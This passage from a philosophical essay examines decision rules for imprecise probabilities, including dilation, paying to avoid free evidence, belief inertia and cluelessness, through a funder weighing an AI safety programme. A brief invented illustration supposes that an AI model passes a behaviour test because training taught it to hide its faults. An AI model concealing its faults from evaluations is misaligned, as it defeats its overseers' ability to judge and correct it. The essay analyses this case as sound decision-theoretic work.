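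With a single probability, research is required below a certain cost and impermissible above it. For a funder who knows nothing about the programme, the probability ranges from 0 to 1, and neither maximality nor E-admissibility requires paying for perfect information, however little it costs. The range includes certainty that the programme will help, in which case the funder should fund it without paying for research, and certainty that it will backfire, in which case the funder should decline without paying.

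Troffaes points out that under both rules, shrinking the credal set never makes more options permissible. Evidence or argument that rules out part of the range can therefore only make the advice more definite. Under the worst-case rule, however, narrowing the range can replace one recommended option with another.

### Insensitivity to small improvements

If perfect information costs 3, both rules permit the funder either to buy it or to fund the programme now, and cutting the cost to 2.1 does not change this. Likewise, if a study costs 1, raising its accuracy from just above 70% to 90% does not change the permissible options. For a funder with a single probability of 0.6, by contrast, any discount on a cost of 4 would make perfect information the better option.

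The philosopher Caspar Hare calls this feature insensitivity to "mild sweetening". *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes a person who has no preference between A and B, prefers a slightly improved A to the original, and still has no preference between the improved A and B. Here A is research at a cost of 3, the improved A is the same research at 2.9, and B is funding now.

The rules do exclude the worse version of an option when the better version is also available. If two researchers offer the same study at 3 and 2.9, the more expensive offer is impermissible. Perfect information is worth 2 more than the 80% study under every distribution, so if the study costs 1, it is impermissible whenever perfect information costs less than 3. The funder can therefore use these rules to choose among similar projects even when the rules don't settle whether to do any research.

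### Cluelessness and the ranking of causes

The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that some decisions about doing good have the same structure as the funder's. She distinguished two kinds of cluelessness about long-run effects. In simple cases, such as whether to help someone across a road, a person has no more reason to expect distant harms than distant benefits, and can reasonably treat them as cancelling out. In complex cases, a person has specific reasons to think one option will have better long-run effects and other specific reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

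Mogensen reports Greaves's example of giving people bed-nets to protect them from malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or may reduce it by leading parents to have fewer children. A larger population may strain the environment more, but it may also produce more inventions. Greaves suggests that a rational person could respond to evidence like this with a set of probability functions.

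Mogensen combines this suggestion with maximality. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it costs between $757 and $3,197 for nets to do as much good as saving a young child's life. The nets are clearly better if only direct effects count.

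His argument has three steps:

- Long-run effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.
- The evidence about these effects is so poor that a reasonable credal set includes at least one distribution on which giving to Make-A-Wish is better.
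- Maximality therefore doesn't require an impartial donor to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

The second step is the weakest, because it rests largely on intuition. Mogensen claims only that nobody has ruled out maximality, and he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities anyway. He expects similar conclusions for projects aimed at the long-term future, including work on the dangers of AI, because there is little evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims.

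E-admissibility gives the same answer when these two charities are the only options, but it might rule out Make-A-Wish on a longer list. Suppose the nets are harmful on one distribution because they increase the population. A family-planning programme might then be better than either charity on that distribution. If each distribution favoured some such programme over Make-A-Wish, but no single programme was better on all of them, Make-A-Wish would still be maximal but not E-admissible, like research at a cost of 5.5. Mogensen doubts that suitable programmes exist, because each would have uncertain side effects of its own.

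In the funder's case, neither funding nor not funding ranks above the other, but research that costs less than 2 still ranks above both. Mogensen's conclusion about two charities therefore doesn't automatically extend to research into which charity is better. It would extend to research whose own long-run effects were equally hard to assess.

### Whether the rules are too permissive

Under maximality, a funder with the range from 0 to 1 may fund the programme, decline it, or pay 9 for perfect information. Critics can fairly say that this gives the funder hardly any advice. Paying 9 is especially hard to defend, since it leaves the funder with 1 at best and −9 at worst. Adding a coin toss as an option rules out paying 9, but funding, declining and paying anything up to 5 for the information all remain permissible.

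Defenders reply that the rules are permissive because the evidence is weak. Bradley and Steele write that maximality "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options". Mogensen adds that rationality cannot require as much pessimism as the worst-case rule does. Bradley and Steele also prove that maximality never requires anyone to refuse free evidence, although it sometimes permits them to.

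Any decision rule for probability ranges must drop part of the standard theory. Maximality drops the requirement that a person can rank any two options. The worst-case rule ranks all options but drops independence, the principle that mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which is better.

A scoring rule may not settle the funder's choice. If perfect information costs 3, the worst-case rule recommends buying it, while the weighted rule with no weight on the worst case recommends funding now. A funder with no reason to prefer one of these rules is left with the same two options that maximality permits. The objection that maximality permits too much is stronger against someone who has good reasons for a particular attitude to ambiguity and ignores them. A funder who has to set a budget must still choose, and some philosophers propose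 further criteria for choosing among the permissible options.

### Losing money through a series of trades

Maximality and E-admissibility can each permit a series of choices that leaves a person worse off. Suppose the funder has agreed to buy perfect information for 3. Both rules permit it to exchange this agreement for funding the programme now, since neither option is better under every distribution. They also permit it to then exchange funding now for perfect information at 3.5. The funder ends up buying the same information for 0.5 more.

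Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that this is a poor way to exploit someone, because the victim may refuse the second exchange. A cautious person can also avoid it by following what he calls a precaution principle. This principle forbids starting on a path that might end in something worse than the option already available and could not end in anything the person prefers to it. But he shows that the principle can itself force a loss. In the funder's terms, his example has four stages:

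1. Buy perfect information for 3.1, or continue.
2. Buy it for 3.2, or continue.
3. Fund the programme now, or continue.
4. Buy the information for 3, or fund the programme and pay a fee of 0.1.

The funder reasons backwards from the end. Both choices are permissible at stage 4, so continuing past stage 3 might lead to funding with a fee, which is worse than funding without one, and could not lead to anything the funder prefers to funding. The precaution principle therefore requires funding at stage 3. At stage 2, the funder is in effect choosing between information at 3.2 and funding, and either is permissible. Continuing past stage 1 might then lead to paying 3.2 and could not lead to anything preferable to paying 3.1. The funder therefore pays 3.1 at stage 1, although it could have waited and paid 3.

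Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* objects that conclusions like his rest on substantive assumptions and so are not theorems. It adds that one crucial assumption in the argument for complete preferences is probably false.

A funder can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse under every distribution than one it has already turned down. After rejecting information at 3.1, it would not pay 3.2 at stage 2. After rejecting funding without a fee at stage 3, it would not pay the fee at stage 4. It would end up either funding the programme or buying the information for 3.

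Gustafsson would object that rejected options are no longer available, so letting them affect a decision is like letting sunk costs affect it. But the funder is choosing between two options it can't rank on the evidence, not trying to recover a loss. By its own standards, it loses nothing by using its earlier choices to decide. The trades show that a funder using these rules has to remember what it has turned down, which a foundation can do by keeping a record. They don't provide a reason to adopt any particular probability.

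### Deferring to a better-informed self

Suppose the funder must choose between two arrangements that depend on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | Fund | Do not fund |
| Second arrangement | Do not fund, and receive 0.1 | Fund, and receive 0.1 |

The first arrangement is worth 10p − 5 and the second is worth 10p − 4.9, so the second is better under every distribution and both rules require it. But if the funder saw the coin land on heads, it would be comparing funding with not funding plus 0.1, and neither is better under every distribution. The same is true for tails. The funder therefore prefers the second arrangement while knowing that it would not prefer it after seeing the coin, whichever way it landed.

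This example adapts Hare's puzzle about final outcomes that a person cannot compare. Some philosophers think a person may always adopt the preferences they know they would have with full information. If they are right, a person in Hare's case does not have to choose the improved gamble, and maximality seems too strict in the funder's case. Hare himself rejects that principle.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that deference fails even when no options are incomparable. Suppose one gamble gives a slightly better prize on heads and another gives that prize on tails. A person who has seen the coin will certainly prefer one of them, but should be indifferent beforehand. Or suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. With full information they would always prefer one of the bets to not betting, but without it, not betting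 may still be the right choice.

Paid research is another example, because a fully informed funder would already know whether to fund the programme and so would never pay for information. A principle of deference that ruled out every option a fully informed self would reject would therefore rule out all paid research.

Francis and Gustafsson also explain why the improved gamble is better. In their example, a coin decides whether someone becomes a lawyer or a poet, and the improved gamble swaps the two results and adds $1 to either salary. Both gambles offer the same chance of the more fulfilling career, but the improved one offers a higher expected income. Similarly, both of the funder's arrangements give the programme an even chance of funding, so disagreement about p does not affect the comparison, leaving only the extra 0.1 to separate them. Once the coin has landed, p matters again and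 the 0.1 is too small to settle the choice.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use a related case to argue against incomparable values. Two people will each have either an artist's life or a banker's life, and neither life is better than the other. In one lottery, a coin flip decides which person becomes the artist and which the banker. In another, both become artists with slightly better lives on heads, or both become bankers on tails. The second lottery gives each person a better prospect. But none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first, so calling it better violates what they call Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.

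The funder's range does not create this conflict by itself, because the final outcomes (10, 0 and −10) are fully ranked. The argument applies to a funder who also cannot compare the futures the programme might bring about. Such a funder could keep incomparable values by rejecting Negative Dominance, the response Tarsney and colleagues consider most natural. Lederman shows that, with incomplete preferences, Negative Dominance also conflicts with the standard independence principle.

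Francis and Gustafsson give a case in which rejecting Negative Dominance seems reasonable. One job offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. Another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and holidays in proportion to their amount should prefer the first job, even if they cannot rank it against either possible result of the second.

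## When evidence widens the range or fails to narrow it

The study that is right 80% of the time narrows the funder's range whichever result it produces. Some other evidence widens a range whatever the result, and some credal sets are so broad that no amount of evidence narrows them. The widening can lead a decision-maker to pay to avoid free evidence. If a range never narrows, research may never settle the decision.

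### Dilation

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this kind of widening in 1993 and called it "dilation". Bradley and Steele illustrate it with two urns, X and Y, which hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from.

If x is the proportion of black marbles in X, the proportion in Y must be 1 − x, so before anyone knows which urn the coin has picked,

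P(black) = ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½

The probability of black is exactly 0.5 however the colours are divided. If someone learns which source the marble will come from, the probability becomes x for X or 1 − x for Y. Because x could be anything from 0 to 1, either piece of evidence widens the probability from a single number to the full range.

Each distribution in the credal set updates on the evidence in the ordinary way. If X holds nine black marbles, the probability of black goes to 0.9 on learning X and 0.1 on learning Y. If X holds only one, the probability goes to 0.1 on learning X and 0.9 on learning Y. The distributions agree beforehand but disagree afterwards because the same evidence raises the probability of black under some of them and lowers it under others.

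A study with a known accuracy can't have this effect on the funder, because a favourable result raises both ends of the range and an unfavourable one lowers both. One of the results may still widen the range. If the range started at 0.8 to 0.95, an unfavourable result from the 80% study would widen it to between 0.5 and 0.83, but a favourable one would narrow it to between 0.94 and 0.99.

An invented AI case has the same structure as the urns. Suppose the funder is confident that the programme has a 0.6 chance of helping, and can see for free whether an AI model trained by the programme's methods behaves well in a test. Good behaviour might mean that the methods work, or that they have taught the model to hide its faults, so the test's accuracy as a guide to the programme could be anything from 20% to 80%. If it is 80%, a pass raises the probability from 0.6 to about 0.86. If it is 20%, a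 pass lowers it to about 0.27. A fail has the opposite effects, so after either result the funder's single probability of 0.6 becomes a range from about 0.27 to 0.86.

### Paying not to learn

Bradley and Steele add a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the person learns which urn the marble will come from, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Afterwards, its expected value ranges from −1 to 3.

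Someone who follows the worst-case rule takes the bet if they don't know the urn, because it is worth 1 under every distribution. If they learn the urn, they refuse, because the bet's lowest value is then −1 and refusing is worth 0. They can foresee that learning leads to 0 and not learning leads to 1, so they would pay any amount below 1 not to be told. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld published a similar problem in 2008. In the AI illustration, supporting the programme without seeing the test is worth 2 to a worst-case funder. The funder would decline after either result, so it would pay up to 2 to avoid seeing a free test.

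The ordinary value of the same information is never negative. If between a quarter and three quarters of the marbles in X are black, the bet is worth taking from either urn, so learning the urn is worth nothing. Outside those limits, it has some value. If all the black marbles are in X, someone who knew that and learned the urn would bet on X and refuse on Y. This is worth 1.5 on average, 0.5 more than betting without learning the urn. The information's value therefore ranges from 0 to 0.5, yet the worst-case bettor treats it as a loss of 1.

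Bradley and Steele explain the difference by imagining the credal set as a committee. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. Each would want to learn which urn it is if they could then decide alone. But the committee decides by the worst-case rule, so it will refuse the bet whichever urn it hears, because of Mr White if it hears "X" and because of Mrs Black if it hears "Y". Both members can foresee this, so both would rather the committee bet without knowing. Good's theorem applies to each of them separately, but it assumes that the person who values the information also makes the choice that follows.

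### What maximality permits

Maximality doesn't tell the person to refuse the bet after learning the urn. Neither betting nor refusing is better under every distribution, so both are permissible, and the person can't predict which they will do. They might act in any of four ways:

| After learning the urn | Value if X holds all the black marbles | Value if Y holds them all | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
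| Bet on either urn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only on X | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bet only on Y | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Refuse on either urn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Mrs Black, learning may therefore be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5. The usual definition of maximality compares single expected values, so Bradley and Steele extend it. In their version, one choice rules out another only if, under every distribution, its lowest possible value is above the other's highest.

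Paying an amount δ to stay ignorant is worth 1 − δ. Mrs Black's figures for learning range from −0.5 to 1.5, so paying never rules out learning, and learning rules out paying only when δ exceeds 1.5. The person may therefore pay up to 1.5 to avoid free evidence, which is more than the worst-case rule's limit of 1. The extra 0.5 reflects the possibility that they will learn which urn it is and then bet on the wrong one.

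That figure depends on how the rule is extended. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, considers a version that treats learning as receiving a set of options, here betting and refusing, and compares the options in one set with those in another. This version also permits paying in the urn case, but only up to 1, because it leaves out plans that bet on one urn and not the other.

Bradley and Steele prove that, under their version of maximality, learning free evidence is always permitted. The proof takes any distribution P in the credal set and considers the option with the highest expected value under P after each possible result. That option must be permissible after that result, since no rival can beat it under every distribution. So one of the things the person may do after learning is to choose P's best option every time. By Good's theorem, doing so is worth at least as much under P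 as choosing without the evidence:

highest value of learning under P ≥ Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e) = value of not learning under P

where g(a, e) is again the probability of result e times the expected value of option a given e. Not learning therefore never rules out learning under P. The same argument works for every other distribution in the set, and Bradley and Steele extend the result to E-admissibility.

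The guarantee is weak because it requires only that one of the person's permissible responses to the evidence be good under each distribution, and the person may choose a different one. Bradley and Steele start with the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, but end with the weaker principle that paying to avoid it must never be the only permissible choice.

They argue that no rule for ranges can do better, because any such rule must give up either complete rankings or independence. Peter Wakker and Seidenfeld each showed in 1988 that giving up independence can make people prefer not to learn something. Suppose someone prefers A to B. Two gambles differ only in what they yield if some event occurs, and this person prefers the one that yields B to the one that yields A. If they find out that the event has occurred, they will switch to A, so by the standards they hold beforehand,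 they do better not to find out. The worst-case bettor has this problem with the urns, preferring to refuse the bet if the urn is known to be X or known to be Y, but to take it if the urn is unknown.

Bradley and Steele's compromise is still hard to accept. They concede that "any sensible person would surely ignore new free evidence" that was unhelpful, and wouldn't pay to avoid learning it. Their bettor could ignore the evidence by betting no matter which urn comes up, which is worth 1 under every distribution. But the bettor can count on doing this only if they can keep to a plan.

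### Choosing step by step or keeping to a plan

Bradley and Steele assume that people choose step by step, treating their own later choices as facts to predict. They compare this with Odysseus, who would most like to listen to the sirens without being tied up and still stay on his ship. He knows that he would jump overboard if left untied, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The alternative, resolute choice, is to pick the best plan in advance and keep to it even if a different action looks better later.

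Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* shows how much this assumption matters. Ye argues that more evidence is always at least as good as less for someone who is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best before the evidence came in, because better evidence makes more plans available. For example, a funder with a study that is 90% accurate can imitate one that is 80% accurate by following the result seven times in eight and doing the opposite otherwise, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. The funder can therefore still carry out any plan that was possible with the less accurate study, as well as some new ones. The extra plans can't make the funder worse off if all the plans are judged by the funder's original standards.

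The argument covers most rules for ranges, but it requires that an option permissible on a long list stay permissible when other options are removed. Minimax regret can violate this condition, as it did when the rival programme led the funder to fund neither. For rules that meet the condition, Ye's result leaves open whether a rational person has to be resolute. Critics object that resolute people sometimes do what they no longer prefer to do. Defenders answer that there is something inconsistent about endorsing a plan for what to do if an event occurs and then abandoning it because the event has occurred. Lara Buchak suggests that the dispute depends on whether a person is a series of momentary decision-makers or a single agent extended over time.

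Iskandar proves a related result for the worst-case rule. The worst-case value of information is never negative if the available plans include those that ignore the information, because every earlier choice then remains available with the same guaranteed value. It can be negative if those plans are missing.

His example has an observed signal z and a hidden factor s, each equal to 0 or 1. A safe option is always worth 0. A risky option is worth 1 if z and s match and −1 if they differ. The credal set runs between a distribution under which they always match and one under which they always differ, and z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under both. Seeing z therefore gives no information about whether the risky option is good. Without the signal, a worst-case decision-maker takes the safe option and gets 0. If they must respond to the signal by taking the risky option after one value of z and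 the safe option after the other, they lose 1 half the time when z and s always differ, so the plan's guaranteed value is −½. The information is then worth −½, but it is worth 0 if they may take the safe option whatever z is.

A foundation that had promised to follow a study's recommendation would be in this position. Iskandar thinks the problem doesn't arise when analysts use these values to set research priorities, because nobody has to act on an inconclusive study. But in the urn example, being able to ignore evidence doesn't prevent the problem, since the worst-case bettor is free to bet after hearing "X" or "Y" but refuses. In the table, the plan to bet on either urn has a guaranteed value of 1, so the information is worth 0 to someone who will carry out that plan and −1 to someone who won't.

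An institution can commit itself in ways that a gambler may not be able to, such as signing the grant agreement before looking at the test or writing down in advance which results would change its mind. This prevents the loss but doesn't make the test useful. Funding the programme only if the model passes is worth 4 if the test is 80% accurate and −2 if it is 20% accurate, while funding regardless is worth 2. A funder that can commit and judges each policy by its worst case will fund regardless, so the test is worth nothing to it. If the funder first established that the test was 80% accurate, the test would be worth 2, so finding out what a test measures can matter more than running it.

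### Whether this counts against ranges

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that paying to avoid information is a reason to reject theories that allow for ambiguity aversion. Marciano Siniscalchi replied that the information still has positive value, but that staying uninformed can also act as a commitment, which may be worth more. On this view, the worst-case bettor pays not to hear which urn it is in order to avoid refusing the bet later. This explains the behaviour but doesn't show that it is reasonable, because the bettor still pays for something that a person with a single probability gets for free.

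Another response is to restrict the credal set. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that worst-case decision-makers avoid these reversals if their set has a property called rectangularity. Roughly, a rectangular set contains every distribution that can be made by taking the probabilities of the evidence from one of its members and the probabilities after each piece of evidence from any of its members. The set in the urn example is not rectangular. It includes a distribution on which X holds only black marbles and one on which Y does, so it would also have to include one on which both urns hold only black marbles and one on which both hold only white.

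With those additions, the probability of black runs from 0 to 1 both before and after the person learns the urn, so the worst-case bettor refuses the bet from the start and learning does no harm. But the bettor has to discard the knowledge that half of the marbles are black, and so gives up a bet worth 1. The funder in the AI illustration would similarly have to give up its well-supported probability of 0.6. This is a lot to give up for consistency, since the original probability was the one thing the person knew.

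Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern argued in 2004 that people with sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information than updating on it. Someone who ignored the urn's identity would keep a probability of 0.5 and take the bet. The result is the same as committing to bet, but it comes from changing the person's beliefs rather than their actions. This approach also requires a way to tell in advance which evidence to ignore, since someone who ignored everything would lose the benefit of the 80% study. Bradley and Steele keep the standard way of updating, which revises each distribution in the set separately, and don't think dilation is a good reason to abandon it.

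According to Ye, Nilanjan Das proposed a specific decision rule in 2023 for people whose probabilities are ranges, and restricted the principle that free evidence is valuable to those who follow the rule. Das traces the conflict to inquiries in which people expect to revise their beliefs in a way that violates a weak form of trust in their later opinions. His remedy is a norm for choices over time. Like resolute choice, it protects the value of evidence by limiting what people may do based on their later beliefs alone.

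Molinari defends ranges without relying on any theory of sequential choice. He starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim is true, while you know nothing about the claim. He covers the heads side with the word "true" if the claim is true and "false" if it is false, and puts the other word on tails. If the coin lands with "true" showing, it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your probability of heads widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if "false" shows. White objects that you know before the toss that your range will widen. If you trust your later, better-informed self, it seems you should have the wide range already, even though you know the coin is fair.

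Molinari answers that you can trust an expert without copying the expert's range. On his principle, you trust your informed self if you find a gamble worth taking on the supposition that your informed self would find it worth taking under every distribution. He proves that people who update their ranges in the standard way always meet this condition. If a gamble has a positive expected value under every distribution after each of several results, its expected value is also positive under every distribution given only that one of those results has occurred.

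In the 80% study, a favourable result makes funding better than not funding under every distribution in the funder's range. The funder can therefore conclude in advance that funding only after a favourable result is better than never funding. In the urn case, however, the bettor will have no definite preference between betting and refusing, whatever the evidence shows, so trusting their informed self gives them no guidance. Molinari accepts that such a person may still be permitted to pay to avoid free evidence. He shows that dilation is compatible with respect for evidence, but not that the evidence is worth gathering. His preference-based account of trust also covers only choices between two options.

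### Belief inertia

Evidence can also leave a range unchanged. If the funder's range for the programme runs from 0 to 1, it still does after a favourable result from the 80% study. The result raises every probability between 0 and 1, but for each of them there is a lower probability that rises to the same value. Even a hundred such studies would leave the range unchanged, as long as each could be wrong.

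When a study's accuracy is known, a small restriction on the starting range solves the problem. If the lower end is 0.01 instead of 0, four favourable results with independent errors raise it to about 0.72. The problem is harder when the funder also has no settled view on how strongly to respond to data, as when it tries to learn a success rate from experience.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* uses a coin with an unknown bias to illustrate belief inertia, in which evidence fails to narrow a range of probabilities. If the initial evidence doesn't rule out any distribution over the possible biases, the probability of heads on the first toss could be anything between 0 and 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the coin looks very close to fair, and every distribution has moved towards 0.5. But the range for the next toss is still 0 to 1, because some distributions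 started out so confident in an extreme bias that 1,000 tosses barely affect them.

Beta distributions, a standard family for describing opinions about an unknown rate, show why. Each has two parameters, α and β, which act like successes and failures that someone has already seen. After y successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

(α + y) / (α + β + n)

The sum α + β, which statisticians call the prior strength, measures how much data it takes to shift the prior opinion. Peter Walley's model fixes this sum at a value s and lets the starting probability be anything between 0 and 1. After y successes in n trials, the probability ranges from y / (n + s) to (y + s) / (n + s), a width of s / (n + s). If s is 2, then 8 successes in 10 trials narrow the range from 0–1 to between 8/12 and 10/12, or 0.67 to 0.83.

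| Prior strength | No trials | 8 successes in 10 trials | 80 successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| 20 | 0 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

If there is no limit on how strong the priors can be, evidence does not narrow the range of probabilities. For example, a beta prior equivalent to 92 earlier successes and 898 earlier failures gives a probability of 0.1 even after 8 successes in 10 trials. For any other probability between 0 and 1, some beta prior gives that probability after the same data.

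Excluding extreme starting probabilities, as the funder's range from 0.4 to 0.8 does, isn't enough to ensure that evidence narrows the range. The philosopher James Joyce suggested, but didn't endorse, combining such a restriction with a ban on priors that give no weight to some stretch of possible biases. Vallinder proves that the range can still fail to narrow under both restrictions. Whatever the data, for every probability inside the starting range there is an allowed prior that ends up there. After ten failures in a row, for example, a prior worth about 800 trials, with a starting probability just below 0.8, still gives 0.79. The range could therefore get wider at the bottom but would never lose any of its interior.

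Joyce accepts inertia in cases like the coin. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the bias also doesn't know how data should change their opinion, so they have no basis for learning. Vallinder replies that Joyce's reasoning applies to nearly everything. If a person's credal set must contain every distribution compatible with their evidence, then before they have any evidence it must contain almost all distributions. Some principles do constrain the set, such as the rule that someone who knows an event's chance is 0.3 should give it a probability of 0.3, but such rules don't determine how likely each possible chance is. The person therefore starts with a range from 0 to 1 for every claim that could be true or false, and many of these ranges never narrow.

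Vallinder concludes that defenders of ranges must let people choose their starting set partly by judgement. This weakens a main argument for ranges, that a single probability goes beyond the evidence. A funder who can't justify 0.6 over 0.59 will also find it hard to justify a prior strength of 2 over 3. But after 80 successes in 100 trials, strengths of 2 and 3 give nearly the same range, whereas if unlimited strengths are allowed, the trials can't narrow the range at all. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia doesn't affect a large class of credal sets, and Walley's model shows that some ranges can start out completely wide and still narrow quickly.

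Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia can also make a person's beliefs depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after receiving some evidence. Two funders with the same evidence and the same list of possibilities could then hold different ranges only because they learnt things in a different order. Xu finds this hard to accept. It is a particular problem for people who defend wide ranges on the grounds that they are unaware of some possibilities, since they expect to keep thinking of new ones.

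### When there are few repeated observations

Even a credal set that evidence can narrow will stay wide if there is too little evidence. Suppose the funder's only evidence about the programme is the record of comparable ones, and the funder uses Walley's model with a strength of 2. After one success, the probability of success ranges from 0.33 to 1, which still includes values at which funding is the worse choice. After three successes and no failures, the range is 0.6 to 1, and funding is better under every distribution in the set. With a strength of 20, the funder would need 21 successes in a row to reach the same conclusion.

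Few programmes for making advanced AI safer can supply such a record, because they differ from each other and their most important outcome, whether they improved the long-run future, may not be visible for decades, if ever. With no trials, the range stays at 0 to 1 whether the strength is 2 or 20.

Researchers can observe other things many times, such as how AI models behave in tests or how long a task they can complete. Those data can narrow the range for the quantity they measure, but they narrow the range for the programme's effect only if the funder knows how the two are related. If good test results might equally well be a sign of safety or of concealment, more of them will make the funder surer of how models behave in tests but no surer of the programme's effect, as in the AI illustration above.

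A worst-case funder with an inert range from 0 to 1 would pay nothing for any number of trials, or even for perfect information. Under maximality, funding and declining are both permissible before the trials and remain so afterwards. The envelope is more informative because it shows that the trials' value depends on the prior. They are worth nothing under very strong priors, because they can't change the decision, but they can be worth a good deal under weaker priors near 0.5. Whether the funder thinks the trials are worth paying for then depends on which priors it considers reasonable.

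Arguments about priors can therefore substitute for data. In the table, 10 trials with a strength of 2 produce the same range as 100 trials with a strength of 20. A convincing reason to exclude the stronger priors would narrow the funder's range as much as 90 more trials. On many questions about AI, people may be able to find such a reason but not get the extra trials.

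## Whether AI strategy research is justified when its effects are indeterminate

The calculations so far assume that research changes only what the decision-maker knows. AI strategy research, which asks what people should do about advanced AI, may change other things. A study might draw a company's attention to a dangerous technique, lead other funders to wait for more evidence, or occupy people who would otherwise have worked on safety directly. It might also attract talented people to the field. If nobody can say whether such effects are good or bad on balance, it may be unclear whether the research is worth doing even if it is free.

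### Research with side effects

Suppose perfect information about the programme is free, but producing it has a side effect whose expected value x could be anything from −3 to +3. Each distribution in the funder's credal set now gives both a probability p and a value of x, and the funder can't rule out any combination of the two. Research is then worth 10p + x.

| Comparison | Difference in expected value | Lowest | Highest |
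|---|---|---|---|
| Research minus funding now | 10(1 − p) + x | −1 | 9 |
| Research minus not funding | 10p + x | 1 | 11 |

Without the side effect, maximality and E-admissibility both required perfect information at any cost below 2. With it, neither rule requires the information even when it is free, because funding now is better if p is 0.8 and x is −3. Neither rule would require the information unless someone paid the funder more than 1 to take it. The side effect also raises the highest cost at which research is permitted, from 5 to 8 under E-admissibility and from 6 to 9 under maximality.

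More generally, if the side effect lies between −k and +k, both rules require research only when it costs less than 2 − k. When k is 3, the most a worst-case funder would pay falls from 4 to 1, and it would fall to 0 if the side effect could be as bad as −4. A funder who uses the weighted rule with equal weights would still pay up to 4, because −3 and +3 average to 0.

A funder with a single expected value for the research's side effects would add it to the value of the information. Good's theorem assumes there are no such side effects.

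The result also depends on how x and p are related. Suppose both depend on how well AI companies use safety findings, so that x rises steadily from −3 when p is 0.4 to +3 when p is 0.8. Research is then worth between 3 and 5 more than funding now, and at least 1 more than not funding, so both rules require it at any cost below 1. A funder who knows only the two separate ranges can't tell whether x and p are related in this way.

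### The case for better-informed successors

Many people think research is the natural response to deep uncertainty because people who know more make better choices. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that someone who doubts the direct ways of improving the far future could fund research or save money for later. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that the case for better information is unusually robust because it holds even if one's model of the future is badly wrong.

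The essayist Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800. This person could not have foreseen most of what mattered over the next two centuries, but might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom were worth promoting. Tomasik suggests these may still be among the best things to promote.

DiGiovanni calls this general approach "capacity-building". It relies on successors who share our values and are aware of more possibilities than we are. He accepts Tomasik's example as evidence for it, but only weak evidence. Familiar social and economic forces largely determined how human lives went after 1800, whereas an impartial altruist also has to consider possibilities such as space settlement by AI systems. Even over those two centuries, the result looks worse if we count farmed animals, because factory farming developed in the same stable and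 prosperous societies.

### High-footprint and low-footprint work

In the last part of his 2025 series on unawareness, DiGiovanni distinguishes "high-footprint" capacity-building, which noticeably changes the world, from "low-footprint" capacity-building, which is meant to change little beyond a person's own knowledge and resources. His examples of high-footprint work are building a movement, spreading values and gaining influence over how people develop or govern advanced AI. Low-footprint work includes saving money, making a few connections with influential people who have very similar priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively.

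He argues that high-footprint work has the same problem as direct attempts to shape the future. Helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might strengthen liberal democratic values, but it might also make the AI more likely to have goals its makers did not intend. Much AI strategy research is high-footprint because researchers publish it to influence companies, governments and funders.

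DiGiovanni thinks even low-footprint work, which seems safer, can backfire. If someone saves money for a better opportunity later, others might copy them instead of funding an urgent project that would have done a great deal of good. Or someone might spend an evening thinking about which projects are robust instead of reading about virtue ethics. This might make some strategies more prominent in their mind and lead them to try one worse than what they would have done by default.

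He expects readers to find these examples petty. He attributes that reaction to giving intended consequences special weight and to treating one's future self as a perfectly coherent extension of one's present self. He agrees that research may help successors find projects that seem good to them. But the person deciding today has to judge the research by today's evidence and consider the chance that it prevents something better.

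DiGiovanni also points out that thinking more could lead a person to an action that is clearly good but not clearly better than what they would otherwise have done. The funder is in this position because research with the side effect is better than not funding under every distribution, but it isn't better than funding now under every distribution.

In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a discussion thread from August 2026, a commenter asked DiGiovanni whether anything he had ever done was better in expectation, on impartial grounds, than an alternative. The commenter offered breathing and thinking more about backfire risks as possible examples. DiGiovanni answered, "I think no", because unintended effects on a cosmic scale dwarf the intended effects of every action.

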